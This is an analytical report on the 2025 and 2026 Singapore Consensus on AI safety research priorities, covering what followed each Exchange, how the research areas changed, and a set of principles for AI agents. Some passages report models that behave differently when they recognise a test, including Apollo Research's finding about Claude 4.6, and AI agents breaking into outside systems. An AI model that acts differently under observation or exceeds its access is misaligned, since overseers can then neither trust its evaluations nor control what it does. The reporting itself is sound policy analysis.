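The Consensus is also more specific about what does not work than about what to do first. The contributors put their names to statements that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, that a few dozen steps of extra training on harmful data can often undo an open-weight model's protections, and that current tools for explaining a model's behaviour are often unreliable. These are awkward admissions for people whose employers sell such systems, and a purely diplomatic document would probably have left them out. Without a record of dissent, though, outsiders cannot tell whether all the contributors accepted these judgements or some let them pass.

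## What followed, and what the second meeting changed

The Consensus reached ministers within three weeks of publication. On 28 May 2025, on the island of Sentosa, Teo chaired a closed round table on digital trust, the meeting she had mentioned when she opened the Exchange. Ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations attended. According to TechNode Global, the Consensus was to be the "foundation" for their discussion and to help turn technical research into practical policies.

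Teo (2025), in *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*, recorded that technical experts presented the three research areas and that the participants "acknowledged" the Consensus as an important document for future global conversations. "Acknowledged" is weaker than "endorsed" or "adopted", the words governments use when they want to commit themselves to a text, and the summary reports no binding commitment. The summary is also the chair's account, so nobody else had to sign it.

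The closest thing to a decision was a call for industry and academia to do joint research, with government funding and incentives for safety work. Teo did not specify an amount, a date or a responsible body. Much of the rest concerned topics the Consensus barely covers, such as teaching citizens to deal with deepfakes and helping small states with few AI resources. The ministers' agenda was apparently broader and more domestic than the researchers'.

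IMDA's officials made their case to a wider audience in *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The OECD's AI Principles, which many governments have endorsed, call for robust, transparent and accountable systems, and the officials argued that the Consensus gives those values "operational clarity". They also expected it to help countries in South-East Asia build local systems that follow international best practice. But the Consensus is mainly a list of unsolved problems, so it offers those countries few methods they can apply now. The officials themselves noted that the region has other governance concerns, which the research priorities leave out. They were giving their own views, so the essay's publication on the OECD's site does not mean the organisation endorsed it.

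### Citations and decisions

People have cited the Consensus, but it is harder to find a decision that would have gone differently without it. At the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026, Eileen Donahoe, a former American special envoy for digital freedom, cited it as a contribution by middle powers, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Teo and Russell also spoke at that session, so some of the panel already knew about the Consensus.

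AI Singapore, the national AI programme, announced its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* on 15 April 2025, before the Exchange met. The call offered up to S$1.2 million per project, and one of its four themes was the control of AI agents, including their alignment, safety and evaluation. Applications opened on 22 May, two weeks after the Consensus came out, but since the call was announced before the Exchange, the overlap probably reflects concerns that Singapore's research funders and the Exchange's organisers already shared.

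It is harder to tell whether the Consensus influenced the national research plan of January 2026. The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) reported that the government would spend over S$1 billion by 2030, with "responsible AI" among the priorities. MDDI announced the plan and had supported the Exchange, so its staff knew the Consensus well. But "responsible AI" could cover almost anything in the Consensus and much else, and the plan has no evident link to it.

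Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub were more confident in their workshop invitation, which promised a chance to influence priorities that would "guide funding and policy decisions across the world". That may still happen, but so far there is public evidence only of citations.

### The second Exchange

The main days of the second Exchange were 18 and 19 May 2026. IMDA gives the dates as 17 to 19 May, perhaps because it counted a day of preliminary events. The 2026 Consensus followed in July, and the official copy is Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

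| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main meeting | One day | Two days |
| Participants | More than 100, from 11 countries | More than 100, from 13 countries |
| Committee | 8 academics | 14 members, including an official and an industry representative |
| Research areas | 3 | 4 |
| Companion report | None | Ten principles for managing AI agents |

All eight members of the 2025 planning committee joined the new steering committee. The six additions included Wan Sie Lee of IMDA and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American developers. Three others came from Chinese organisations: Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Five of the 14 members worked at Chinese organisations, up from two of eight the year before, and there was still nobody from Europe.

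The secretariat supporting the committee had four people from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute. Concordia AI also supplied one of the three lead writers; the other two were Casper and Mindermann. The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's group, had seven people on the contributor list, more than any AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI had one. The second meeting therefore did little to correct the first one's tilt towards people who fear catastrophe.

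The bigger change was among the Chinese contributors. In 2025 they had come from universities, state-backed laboratories and policy organisations. This time they included staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, though still no one from DeepSeek. Alibaba and ByteDance build some of China's most widely used models, so people who might have to carry out the research could now comment on the priorities.

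The regional balance improved slightly, with an official from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and a contributor from the United Nations Development Programme. The American government remained oddly absent, as the 2026 list appears to contain nobody from a US government body. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #54* (2025), like Wired, had reported that the American safety institute took part in the first Exchange. The centre had its own people among the 2025 contributors, so the report deserves some weight, although it may repeat what others had written.

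The drafting worked much as before. The writers reported a "high level of expert agreement" but again published no votes or dissents.

### What the 2026 Consensus changed

Societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse that prevention misses, became the fourth research area. In 2025 it had been part of the chapter on control. The contributors separated it because a year of growing incidents had convinced them that prevention was not enough.

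A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. The contributors estimated that such models were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If a closed model can help with a serious attack today, defenders may have less than a year before a similar model is available to everyone. They could use that time on measures that don't depend on the model refusing to help, such as repairing vulnerable software or getting DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences.

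The contributors also revised the priorities within the original three areas. They gave cyber misuse higher priority after Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model for a largely automated campaign in 2025, and after newer models raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Several developers said their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of misuse for biological weapons.

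A third group of changes concerned tests that the model can undermine. Some models had begun to recognise when they were being tested and to behave differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. In 2025 the contributors had treated loss of control mostly as a question about the future, but a year later they described AI that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing. This gives both camps a present problem to work on, though they still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

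Some present harms also received more attention. A new guide for policymakers sorts the research into seven policy areas, including child safety and mental health. Both followed real harms, including a sharp rise in sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent, and suicides involving chatbots. Inequality and employment, which were listed with mental health in 2025, still have no policy area of their own, although Teo named jobs as one of her four main concerns when she opened the meeting.

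The guide also partly answers the complaint that the first Consensus set no priorities. Under each heading, it lists the research that experts judged most urgent, so a funder who cares about cyberattacks now has a shortlist. It offers no new help with choosing between headings, such as cyberattacks and mental health.

The companion report on AI agents is a different sort of document, because it deals with practice as well as research. Its ten principles follow the life of an agent:

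- **Design and development:** least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task requires), traceable identity, and auditability.
- **Testing and deployment:** validated deployment, adversarial resilience, and multi-agent stability, since agents that work well alone may fail together.
- **Operation and monitoring:** runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, and human oversight.

For each principle, the writers describe the governance background in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, and then the technical measures that companies use. This is more useful than a list of open research problems to a firm that wants to give an agent access to its email. Some principles are mature enough to have tools that work across different products, while the behaviour of many agents together is still a subject of research. The writers relied heavily on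 information from leading developers, so the principles are probably a better guide to what careful companies already do than to what they should do but don't.

### Money and joint research

Bengio and colleagues wanted the first Consensus to make research on safety and evaluation more effective and to get scientists and policymakers talking. Those conversations clearly happened, through a ministerial round table, a second Exchange, and an effort by the United Nations Development Programme, IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect that Exchange with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. GovInsider's article from Geneva, *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, described the 2026 Consensus but did not report that the UN had adopted it.

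The record on research is much thinner. The 2026 Consensus still finds that investment in AI capabilities outpaces safety efforts. A 40-page document was unlikely to reverse that in a year, and research funding is slow. AI Singapore's own call took more than eight months from the announcement to the planned start of the projects, so even a funder who acted on the Consensus immediately in May 2025 might have had few results by May 2026.

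The contributors also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and someone holds them to account. Preventing those incidents would have required policy, which the Consensus leaves out. The argument for research is stronger where no good method exists, as with models that recognise when they are being tested. Excluding policy made agreement possible in 2025, but it also limits how much harm the agreement can prevent.

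In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for the projects prioritised through the Consensus, and hoped they would lead "from dialogue to action". She named no funder, amount or project. A year earlier she had promised to go from questions to action. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly announced a grant under the Consensus, though private offers may well exist.

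After the second meeting, Singapore made agreements with two companies whose staff had contributed to both Exchanges. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reported the first, with Microsoft, in June, less than a month after the meeting. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed in October to technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models. The personal contacts may have helped, but Anthropic announced its agreement at the opening of its Singapore office, and a company with a new office has other reasons to want good relations with the government.

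Joint research has also taken place, though between friendly countries. Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart tested whether AI agents could do ordinary office and customer-service work without leaking data. Across 12 tasks, they found that an agent could finish the job correctly and still mishandle the data, so a test that checks only the result would miss the problem. Participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries took part in a separate red-teaming challenge in 2026. The Consensus calls for these kinds of evaluation, but IMDA had run a similar regional challenge before the first Exchange, and neither project credits the Consensus.

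No joint US-Chinese project appears to have come out of the Exchange. Even if one did, the Consensus might not be the reason, since AI researchers in rival countries often work together anyway, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. Chinese and Western scientists also kept meeting through the older International Dialogues on AI Safety, which held its fifth session in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* names Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell as the founders of that series. All four were on the Exchange's steering committee, so it would be hard to tell which of the two had led to a particular collaboration.

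Ideas from the Consensus were prominent in Singapore's diplomacy that autumn. Tan Kiat How, a minister of state at MDDI, told a forum on China on 24 September that countries could agree on evaluations, when extra safeguards should apply and incident reporting, even if they regulated AI differently. These topics are close to the 2025 list of areas of mutual interest. But Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, connected the speech to a more immediate cause, the alarm over AI agents that had broken into outside computer systems.

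A month later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland. Interested countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then test secure ways to exchange it. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that he wanted to include near misses, which existing rules may not require anyone to report, and that he used aviation as his model. The Consensus also uses the aviation comparison. Wong's government had paid for two meetings that recommended such sharing, so some influence is plausible, but aviation is also the first example most people would think of.

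By then, the United States and China were making their own first efforts at a government dialogue on AI, according to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), a report on Singapore's speech to the UN General Assembly. There is no evidence that those talks grew out of the Exchange.
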